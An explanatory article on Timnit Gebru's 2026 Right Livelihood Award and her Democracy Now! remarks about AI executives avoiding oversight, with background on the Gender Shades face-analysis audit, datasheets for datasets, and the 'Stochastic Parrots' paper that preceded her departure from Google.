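# Timnit Gebru's 2026 Right Livelihood Award and the argument that AI executives escape oversight

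## The award and the October 2026 interview

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist in the United States who studies the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does to people and the power of the companies that build it. On 30 September 2026, Right Livelihood, a foundation in Stockholm, named her one of the four winners of its annual Right Livelihood Award, which newspapers often call the "Alternative Nobel". The next day, in an interview with Democracy Now!, an independent American news programme, she said that the heads of the leading AI companies talk up the power of their products and want to police themselves to avoid answering to existing law. She also doubted that AI threatens humanity's survival. Many AI researchers disagree with her about this, including some who distrust the companies as much as she does.

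Gebru grew up in Ethiopia in a family of Eritrean origin. She fled political violence and applied for asylum in the United States when she was 16, according to the Carnegie Corporation's short profile *Timnit Gebru* (2023). She later took a doctorate at Stanford University's AI laboratory. Verso Books' *Timnit Gebru* traces her career from there through Apple and Microsoft to Google, where she became co-lead of the team on the ethics of AI in 2018. She left Google in December 2020 amid a dispute over a research paper. Most accounts call it a dismissal, but Bergt's profile for the German daily taz, *Kämpferin für eine bessere Technologie* (2026), notes that Google said at the time that she had resigned. In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research organisation. She also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers in the field. Scientific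 American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* lists her book *The View from Somewhere*, a memoir and manifesto, as forthcoming.

The paper behind the Google dispute was about large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. AI chatbots use these models to produce answers one prediction at a time, each based on the words already on the screen. *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025), the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's profile of Gebru, describes large language models as "designed to reproduce the patterns in human language". One of the oldest disagreements between Gebru and her critics is over how much such a system can be said to know.

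### The prize

Jakob von Uexkull, a Swedish-German philanthropist, created the award in 1980 after failing to get a new Nobel Prize established. Accounts differ on whom he asked. Demokraatti's *Postimerkkikeräilijän säätiö palkitsi tekoälytutkijan* (2026), a Finnish news report, says the Nobel Foundation turned down proposals for prizes in environmental protection and development. *Right Livelihood*, an article by the German broadcaster DW, says the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which awards the peace prize, declined an environmental award. Von Uexkull then sold part of his stamp collection and put up the money himself, about a million dollars according to DW. The prize has no connection with the Nobel Prizes, though the Right Livelihood foundation announces it a few days before them each autumn.

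Von Uexkull told DW that Nobel Prize winners "are taken seriously", and he wanted the same for people working on pollution, poverty and human rights. Some winners of his award were already well known: The Brussels Times' *Alternative Nobel Prizes for people and groups* names the children's author Astrid Lindgren (1994), the whistleblower Edward Snowden (2014) and the climate activist Greta Thunberg (2019). For most of the 200 or so laureates, though, the title brings attention and access. Gebru benefited within a day, when Democracy Now! put "Alternative Nobel" in the headline of her interview.

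Anyone can nominate a candidate. According to Right Livelihood's account of the selection, its staff look into each nominee's activities and reputation from March to August. They consult independent experts, read the literature and sometimes visit people at work. They give their findings to a jury of board members, former laureates or their representatives, and outside experts. In 2025 the file ran to 600 pages and the jury met online for four days, according to Right Livelihood's *Four days. Over one hundred choices* (2025). The jurors must agree unanimously. A jury member told the foundation in an interview that if one juror wants to know more about a nominee, they postpone the case to the following year. The criterion is "maximum impact for a just, peaceful and sustainable world for all".

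That yardstick and the make-up of the jury both matter for what follows. The jury includes the Nigerian environmentalist Nnimmo Bassey, the Afghan physician and human rights activist Sima Samar, and Paul Walker, an arms-control specialist who once organised an American inspection of Russian chemical weapons. Of the listed jurors, Juliane Kronen seems to have the closest link to computing, as a former partner at the Boston Consulting Group who headed its information technology work for telecoms companies. A prize from this jury is good evidence that experienced campaigners think Gebru's work important, but weak evidence on technical questions such as how reliable a language model is, even allowing for the experts whom the staff consult.

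For 2026 the jury had 200 nominations from 72 countries to choose from, the Associated Press (2026), in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*, reported. The year before, by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's count (2025), there were 159 nominees from 67 countries. All four of the 2026 laureates are women or organisations with women at their head. Apart from Gebru they are:

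- Jalila Haider, a Pakistani human rights lawyer and the first woman from her Hazara community to enter the profession. Her firm has helped more than 600 activists and human rights defenders recover their freedom to travel.
- The Rural Women's Assembly, a movement of more than 178,000 small-scale farmers in 11 countries of Southern Africa. Its members run 24 sites where they grow and preserve local seed, and they defend the practice of saving and exchanging it.
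- The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, which volunteer lawyers founded in 1994 and which has won cases on disability rights, free schooling and compensation for victims of Soviet repression. The foundation honoured it for keeping up that work during "an autocratic crackdown".

The amount of prize money is less clear. Demokraatti reports a sum of one million Swedish kronor, about 88,000 euros, but does not say whether each laureate gets that sum or all four share it. Split equally, it would be 250,000 kronor each, or about 22,000 euros. The foundation's 2026 announcement gives no figure. Past practice supports both readings. In 2013 each paid laureate received 500,000 kronor and some laureates received no cash, according to the European Environment Foundation's *Right Livelihood Award*. In 2023 three laureates shared one cash prize and a fourth took an honorary award, and the foundation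 told reporters that it could not disclose the amount for security reasons (Taipei Times, 2023). A shared million would leave each 2026 laureate with half of what a paid laureate received in 2013, which makes a million apiece somewhat more likely. The foundation also gives laureates lasting publicity and, where they need it, help with their security.

The foundation scheduled the presentation for the evening of 1 December at Södra Teatern, a theatre in Stockholm, with a livestream. Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) lists the host as Nazanine Moshiri, a former war correspondent who now advises a German peace organisation, and the motto as "Power wrote the story. They chose to rewrite it."

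### What the foundation honoured, and how the programme put it

The foundation gives each laureate a one-sentence citation. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) says the jury honoured Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for "pioneering digital technology rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) describes the award differently, as being for her work "investigating the harms and hype behind the global buildup" of AI.

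"Harms" is a reasonable gloss. The Associated Press reports that the foundation also said Gebru's work exposes damage AI systems already do, above all to communities that face discrimination. "Hype" is the journalists' emphasis. The citation contains neither the word nor any judgement on whether AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do. The emphasis is natural given what Gebru has published, and Democracy Now! was not alone in it: Bergt opens the taz profile by praising her for taking AI seriously without inflating its abilities. The programme also omits the second half of the citation, which is about building a different kind of technology.

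The difference affects how much the prize can support what Gebru said in the interview. The citation doesn't address human extinction. The foundation did list "unchecked AI development" among the power structures that the 2026 laureates confront, but someone who fears that AI will kill everyone could endorse that phrase as readily as Gebru. Ole von Uexkull, the founder's nephew and the foundation's executive director, spoke of rules that "Silicon Valley's most powerful men" had assumed were theirs alone to write. That is close to Gebru's view of the companies, but it doesn't address extinction either. If the jury kept to its usual calendar, it chose her in late August, a month before she spoke to Democracy Now!, so its decision could not have been based on the interview.

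The jury put the struggle over control first when it honoured Gebru. The emphasis was different in 2025, when one of the laureates was Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer and "civic hacker". The New Arab's *Activists from Sudan receive human rights award* quotes the foundation as honouring Tang for using digital technology "to empower citizens, renew democracy and heal divides". The citation was entirely about what technology can do for the public.

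### The interview of 1 October

Two days before the interview, on Tuesday 29 September, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments for AI. Nermeen Shaikh, one of the programme's two presenters, began with that news. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), a transcript reposted on the news site Truthout, lists guests including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Viewers then heard Trump say, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead." A week earlier, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had briefed Security Council ambassadors on the risks of AI at the United Nations in New York. Gebru was responding to both the executives' warnings and their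 voluntary commitments.

The interview's headline has circulated more widely than its contents. Democracy Now! ran it as "The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight", followed by Gebru's name. Truthout's version ends "AI Researcher Timnit Gebru Says" and shortens the rest, so that the risk becomes the "AI Company CEOs" themselves. That changes a claim about conduct that a government could stop into one about a class of people. Neither outlet puts "real existential risk" in quotation marks, though both use them freely for other phrases of hers. The headlines alone are therefore not enough to attribute the phrase to her, and it is best treated as the programme's wording for her position.

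Researchers use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation, and the headline plays on this meaning. Executives who avoid oversight may do great damage, but the claim that they could end civilisation needs further argument, which the programme's summary does not give. Read as rhetoric, the headline means that people are worrying about the wrong thing.

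What the programme does report can be set out as four claims. Since it mixes her words with its own, the table separates them.

| Claim | Gebru's words, as quoted | The programme's words |
|---|---|---|
| Companies market faulty systems as all-powerful | "faulty, unreliable systems"; "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" | Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei as the examples |
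| Fears of extinction are exaggerated | None | "skepticism"; "overblown" |
| Companies want to regulate themselves so as to escape liability | "self-policing and self-regulation"; "liable through existing laws" | "lobbying for"; "to avoid being held" |
| The result is regulatory capture | "what is actually happening is regulatory capture"; "a ploy for regulatory capture" | AI companies as the ones behind the ploy |

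Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would outdo the best people at almost every mental task. Gebru accuses executives of marketing their systems as superintelligent, and the strength of that accusation depends largely on which systems they were talking about. An executive who expects to build a superintelligence in a few years is making a forecast, which can be wrong without being dishonest, but selling customers today's chatbot as a superintelligence would be false advertising. Gebru also contrasts "faulty" with "superpowerful" as though a system couldn't be both, yet a program that makes silly mistakes can still do serious harm if its owners connect it to enough of the world. Her critics rely heavily on this point. She has to reply that the faults come first, because a company that advertises an all-knowing machine draws attention away from the errors its customers are living with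 now.

The programme only paraphrases Gebru's view on extinction, and "overblown" is vague. It could mean that the probability is much lower than the companies suggest, that the danger is far off, or that the subject gets more public attention than it deserves, whatever the probability. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred might agree that talk of near-certain doom is overblown and still want governments to treat the matter as urgent. Gebru's claim therefore can't be refuted just by showing that the risk is above zero, or confirmed just by showing that some executive exaggerated.

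Self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce on themselves, without legal penalties. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, usually with a duty to pay for it. Democracy Now! names no statute in its summary, but the obvious candidates are the laws on defective products, misleading customers and discrimination, which cover harm by a machine whether or not legislators had AI in mind. A voluntary promise does not cancel these laws, so a company that signs one can still be sued. The quoted phrases leave out how self-regulation would help companies escape liability, which would require it to change what other people do. Officials might bring fewer cases because the industry appears to be dealing with the problem, or legislators might shelve a bill or pass one that replaces stricter rules. Any of these can happen, and each would leave evidence. The word "avoid" also implies a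 motive, which is harder to check, because a company that sincerely worries about safety and one that only wants to prevent lawsuits may sign the same document.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the industry they ought to restrain. An agency may draw its staff and information from the firms it oversees, or large firms may help write requirements that only large firms can afford to meet. Gebru's two phrases refer to different stages of capture. A "ploy" is an attempt, which may fail, while the claim that capture "is actually happening" requires evidence about government as well as about what companies want. This charge is also in some tension with the one about self-regulation, since an industry that regulates itself has no regulator to capture. The two are compatible if the state lends its authority to the industry's own rules, as a president arguably does by announcing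 them at the White House. Whether that amounts to capture depends on what officials then do with existing laws.

Gebru's claims are also more independent of one another than the interview's headline suggests. If the extinction warnings are sound, companies could still exploit them to get the rules they like, and Gebru would be right about capture but wrong about the risk. If the warnings are badly exaggerated but the executives believe them, the public would be worrying about the wrong danger, though no one would have set out to deceive it. Truthout's page for the interview linked to an opinion piece by Talia Ringer, published three days earlier, under the headline "AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit Them", a claim that a reader could fully accept while still fearing AI.

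## The 2018 audit of face-analysis software

Gebru criticized commercial AI products well before today's chatbots existed, and her best-known evidence concerns face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that label a photographed face male or female. Joy Buolamwini was then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Gebru worked for Microsoft, which made one of the three programs. The study was an algorithmic audit, a test of a finished AI system, often by outsiders, that measures its errors and whom they affect.

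### A new set of faces

Developers usually test such software on a benchmark, a fixed collection of photographs with known answers. For years the standard benchmark for face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose celebrity photographs were by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One system scored 97.35% on it, but its developers did not report results by race or sex, so the score was little evidence of how accurate the system was for black women.

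Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whether two newer benchmarks were suitable for the audit. IJB-A contained photographs of 500 public figures, released in 2015 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Its makers had set out to include faces from many parts of the world. Adience covered 2,284 people. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the Adience faces clear enough to label. Only 22 people in IJB-A, or 4.4%, were darker-skinned women, too few to show much about how well a program handles their faces.

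They therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Parliamentarians are also public figures, and their governments post the portraits under permissive licences. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

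The authors sorted people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. They used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types. Types I to III counted as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", a coarse division that reduces the effect of misjudging a photograph by one step. The scale itself is biased, since three of its six steps can apply to people whom others see as white. The labellers judged sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only two categories because the products offered only two, and the authors acknowledge that this fails to address transgender people.

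### What the average concealed

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They included a Chinese product because earlier research had found that Asian and Western face-recognition systems each did better on faces from their own region. None of the companies reported accuracy on existing benchmarks or described the training photographs in its documentation. The table gives the share of each group's faces that the products mislabelled.

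| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product was wrong about darker-skinned women more than a third of the time, while guessing at random between the two possible answers would be wrong half the time. A customer who saw only the overall figure would have thought the product was 87.9% accurate.

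The overall error rate is an average of the four groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs. For IBM it is 0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3, or about 12.1%. Whoever assembles the benchmark sets those weights. With the mix of people in IJB-A, the same four error rates give 0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3, or about 5.1%. IBM's overall error rate would fall by more than half, while its error rate for darker-skinned women would still be 34.7%.

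Lower photo quality in the African portraits is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal did vary more in pose and lighting, so the authors looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the parliament had the widest range of skin types. The pattern held, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's product made no other errors on the South African portraits. That set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, which makes the comparison somewhat less certain.

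The cause of the errors is less certain. Face++ mislabelled only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone does not explain its errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin type may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training photographs. They could not check this without the companies' data.

### What the companies changed, and what they disputed

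The auditors sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names two months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the other two within about 190. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, about 4% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The repeat test also covered two companies that the first audit had not. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.5%. Neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

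The companies' response suggests, but does not prove, that public embarrassment works. The changes came quickly, the gains for darker-skinned women were large, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The 2018 paper also described the benchmark in enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune a product to those particular faces.

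Some of the disagreement over numbers comes from differences in method. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors took whichever label scored higher. Both figures can be right, but IBM's applies only to customers who discard answers with lower confidence scores.

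Amazon objected more strongly. According to VentureBeat, it claimed that an updated version showed "no difference" in accuracy between ethnic groups, and complained that the paper did not state a confidence threshold. The IBM episode shows that the complaint about the threshold was fair. The accuracy claim rested on Amazon's internal tests, and a better new version does not refute a measurement of the old one. Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, also called the research "misleading" because it used facial analysis as a proxy for facial recognition, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, accused journalists of confusing the two in its *Note to Press* (2019), and called them "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

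### From labelling a face to naming a person

Amazon and the think tank were right that these are different tasks. NIST distinguishes recognition, which identifies who is in an image, from analysis, which determines something about the image, such as the person's age. A program that guesses sex picks one of two labels. A recognition program turns each face into a set of numbers, scores how similar each pair of faces is, and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. It may compare two photographs, as at passport control, or search for one photograph in a database of millions.

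Ethan Zuckerman, who advised Buolamwini at MIT, made a related point in *Alondra Nelson, Biden's Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*, an episode of his podcast Reimagining the Internet. He said an audit answers a very specific question, but in conversation the result quickly turns into "computer vision is racist". He thinks there is a good case for that broader claim, but it needs other evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru left face identification to future research.

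NIST has since done much of that research. A recognition program makes a false negative when it misses a true match, often because the photograph is bad, and a false positive when it matches two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says false positives happen even with pristine images and may occur because the training data had too few faces from some group. Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

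The best programs are now very accurate in good conditions. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, says the top program in January 2025 missed about one true match in 800 at a threshold that allowed one false match in 33,000. Large gaps remain between groups, mostly in false matches. For the top program in March 2025, NIST measured about one false match in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Across the ten best programs, West Africans had on average about 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans.

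These ratios need careful interpretation because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, the narrow groups are small, and wrong names on visa photographs may create apparent false matches. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told the federation that in practice the gap between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5. The make-up of the database also matters. In an example from December 2025 in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false alarms as searches for European women, and searches for West African women about 19 times as many. The database held over three times as many East Asian as European women, which gave the program more chances to make errors, but far too few to explain a factor of 200. It held fewer than half as many West African as European women, so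 their number in the database cannot explain their higher rate.

Accuracy does not seem to require these gaps. NIST (2019) found that the most equitable programs for searching databases were also among the most accurate. According to FAS, some leading developers have since narrowed the gaps, while others have let them widen. Gebru and Buolamwini's broader concern has therefore held up for face recognition, which their own experiment did not test.

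### Arrests after a false match

Face recognition is harder in police searches than in NIST's tests, because a surveillance image may be blurred or show half a face. By March 2026, FAS had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, mostly of black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. These counts are not error rates, and they miss any arrest that never reached a lawyer or a reporter.

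The case of Angela Lipps shows that the harm from a false match depends partly on what officers do with it. Police arrested Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her lawsuit, which says software linked her social media photograph to the picture on a fake ID. She did not look like the woman in the banks' surveillance footage. Lipps spent about six months in custody, part of it while the Tennessee authorities dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. She was released on Christmas Eve, after bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Lipps is white, so the higher error rates for black and Asian faces do not explain her case. If her account is correct,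 a more careful investigation could have prevented the arrest despite the faulty match.

Robert Dillon, a Florida man, sued several police agencies in June 2026 over an arrest two years earlier. He alleges that the software reported "a 93% match" with a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. NIST warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities. The sheriff's office that runs the system replied, in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026), that its results "are never 'matches'" and that liability rests solely with any officer who treats such a result as enough to justify an arrest. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported a further case in Jacksonville that September.

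In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's wrongful-arrest suit against a detective go ahead. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), and Osorio still has to prove his case.

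These suits bear directly on Gebru's argument that existing law covers harm from AI. The Kentucky judge needed no AI statute to reach that conclusion. But the defendants named in the reports are officers, police agencies and a city, not the companies that built the software. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a rare example of a company that was penalized, and it used the technology rather than building it. Federal regulators barred it from using face recognition in its stores for five years, after false matches led staff to confront innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched.

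### Datasheets

An audit finds errors only once a product is on sale. Gebru and several colleagues proposed an earlier check in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In electronics every component comes with a sheet that describes its properties and limits, and they wanted the same for the data that developers use to train and test AI. A datasheet asks the makers of a dataset:

- why they created it, and who paid for it
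- what it contains, including which groups of people and in what proportions
- how they collected the data, and whether the people in it agreed
- how they cleaned and labelled it
- which uses it suits, and which to avoid
- how they will distribute it, and who will maintain it.

Any developer who read a datasheet for IJB-A would have learned that only 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women. Gebru later called for similar documentation of the text used to train language models.

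Researchers have taken up the idea more readily than companies have. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) treats Gebru's paper as the field's baseline, but it uses language models to extract the answers from existing descriptions of datasets, which would be unnecessary if most datasets came with a datasheet. A completed datasheet may also be vague or wrong, so *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme in which each entry must cite the passage that supports it and give a reason. According to FAS, commercial face-recognition developers still generally give no details of their training data, much as Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2017.

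The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the technical file for a high-risk system to include, where relevant, "datasheets" on the training data, its origin and how the developer selected and labelled it. Developers must give this file to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but they do not have to report how well the data represents different groups.

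In June 2026 Gebru told Scientific American that her field is "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said basic practices "are just not being followed", including appropriate documentation and keeping test data separate from training data. If the test questions are in a program's training data, it can score well by reproducing the answers, and without a record of that data an outsider has little chance of finding out.

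## The 2021 paper on large language models and the exit from Google

By 2020 developers were training language models on collections of text too large for anyone to read, and so too large to document with a proper datasheet. That September Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of these models. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with five others, four of them from Gebru's team at Google. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) surveyed existing research in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and ran no experiments of their own. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without understanding them.

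The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" BERT, a Google model used in the company's search engine, had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google researchers described in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" accepts that growth had brought better results, but argues that developers were competing on size without working out the costs or who would bear them.

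### Whose words the models learn from

Bender and colleagues explain why even a huge sample of the web does not represent humanity fairly. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Harassment drives some groups off the big sites, and the smaller sites where they talk among themselves attract fewer links, so programs that collect web pages are less likely to find those sites. OpenAI gathered the text for its model GPT-2 by following links that Reddit users had posted. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors.

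Developers then filter what they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI favoured web pages that resembled the ones Reddit users had linked to. Another collection, which Google used for Switch-C, excludes every page containing any of about 400 taboo words. This filter removes a lot of pornography, but also pages on which gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Reddit users chose the web pages used to train GPT-2 but did not necessarily write them, so their age and sex are only an indirect guide to the text. The paper also asserts that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population, without citing a measurement of either share. It has firmer evidence that models absorb prejudice, whatever its source. Researchers had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people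 with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Several models were also more biased against people in two disadvantaged groups than their bias against each group would predict, much as the face-analysis programs had done worst on darker-skinned women.

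Drawing on Gebru's earlier work, Gebru and her co-authors want developers to budget for documentation at the start and to collect only as much text as that budget covers. Otherwise, they warn, developers build up "documentation debt" by collecting data without describing it until there is too much to describe afterwards. This limit would have reduced performance, because models of this type kept improving as they got more data. The co-authors consider the problem in one case, automatic captions for deaf people, which had improved partly thanks to language models. They suggest that there may be other routes to better captions, and that developers could watermark synthetic text to limit misuse if large models did prove necessary. They say little about how much performance a general limit on data would sacrifice.

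Large models also take up researchers' time. About 26% of the papers Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Many researchers were devising language tests for such models to beat, and some models were beating them by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. Bender and colleagues thought some of this effort should go to methods that need less data, especially since more than 90% of the world's languages, with over a billion speakers between them, had little or no language technology. The focus on size looks much better justified now than it did in 2021 because of what large models have since achieved, but we don't know what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money.

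Google would object most often to the paper's section on energy, which is partly about fairness. Bender and colleagues ask why people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to the sea, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones in Dhivehi, their language. They base the scale of that harm on an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

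### From internal review to departure

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, knew about the paper by October 2020. When Gebru told him she was drafting it, he said it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021).

Dean and Gebru describe the internal review differently. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. Both accounts may be accurate, since Gebru could have consulted colleagues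 informally without completing the formal review. Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the submission.

On Thursday 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google's research division, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia ordered her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing criticisms of the paper, but Kacholia had told him only to read it aloud, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to the document, as Gebru recalled it and recorded it in her notes, the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and Google had designed its own language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had carried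 out the order.

Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, she told Kacholia she would remove her own name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had time to make sure her team could cope. The second went to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. In it, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

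Kacholia rejected the conditions on 2 December. She wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," and added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru, who was on holiday, first heard from a member of her team that she had supposedly resigned.

Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru said that Google had fired her, and that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. Google's version has some basis, because she had said she would leave if it refused her terms. But "dismissal" seems the better word, because she had not chosen to leave that day, and Kacholia justified the hurry by criticizing her conduct, which is a reason for dismissing someone.

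When MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) appeared two days later, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. By 15 December, more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed. The letter called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Fortune (2020) reported that Google declined to comment on it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in an internal email that the company must "accept responsibility" for a prominent black woman having "left Google unhappily". According to Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru objected that he had not apologized for what Google did to her.

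In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru. Mitchell had used a script to retrieve notes on alleged discrimination from her work email, and Google accused her of taking confidential documents. The paper came out the following month with four of its seven authors named. According to the acknowledgements, an employer made some of the others remove their names. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", probably a joke about Gebru's six-page reply, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

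Why Google acted as it did remains unclear. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew as it got closer to search and advertising, where Google makes its money. Other people suspected a turf war with other ethics teams. A Google researcher described Gebru's manner with colleagues as "very far outside the norm", and managers had clashed with her over diversity for two years. A later case gave some support to the suspicion of censorship. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had altered a paper on language models to play down the problems and remove mentions of Google's own technology.

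Whatever the motive, Google's managers could stop staff from publishing criticism of an important product under the company's name, and nobody outside the company had to approve the decision. In an interview with MIT Technology Review that December, Gebru said she could not understand how anyone still expected technology companies to "self-regulate", a conclusion she would repeat in 2026. She wanted them to continue ethics research, but thought it needed outside oversight and legal protection for whistleblowers and other employees.

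### Google's objections

Dean's scientific objections in his email were that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and on reducing their bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, found this odd. He said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned work on shrinking models and measuring bias but argued that such work was not enough. Dean's complaint could still be correct, but authors can usually fix a missing citation in an afternoon, so it hardly explains an order to withdraw the paper.

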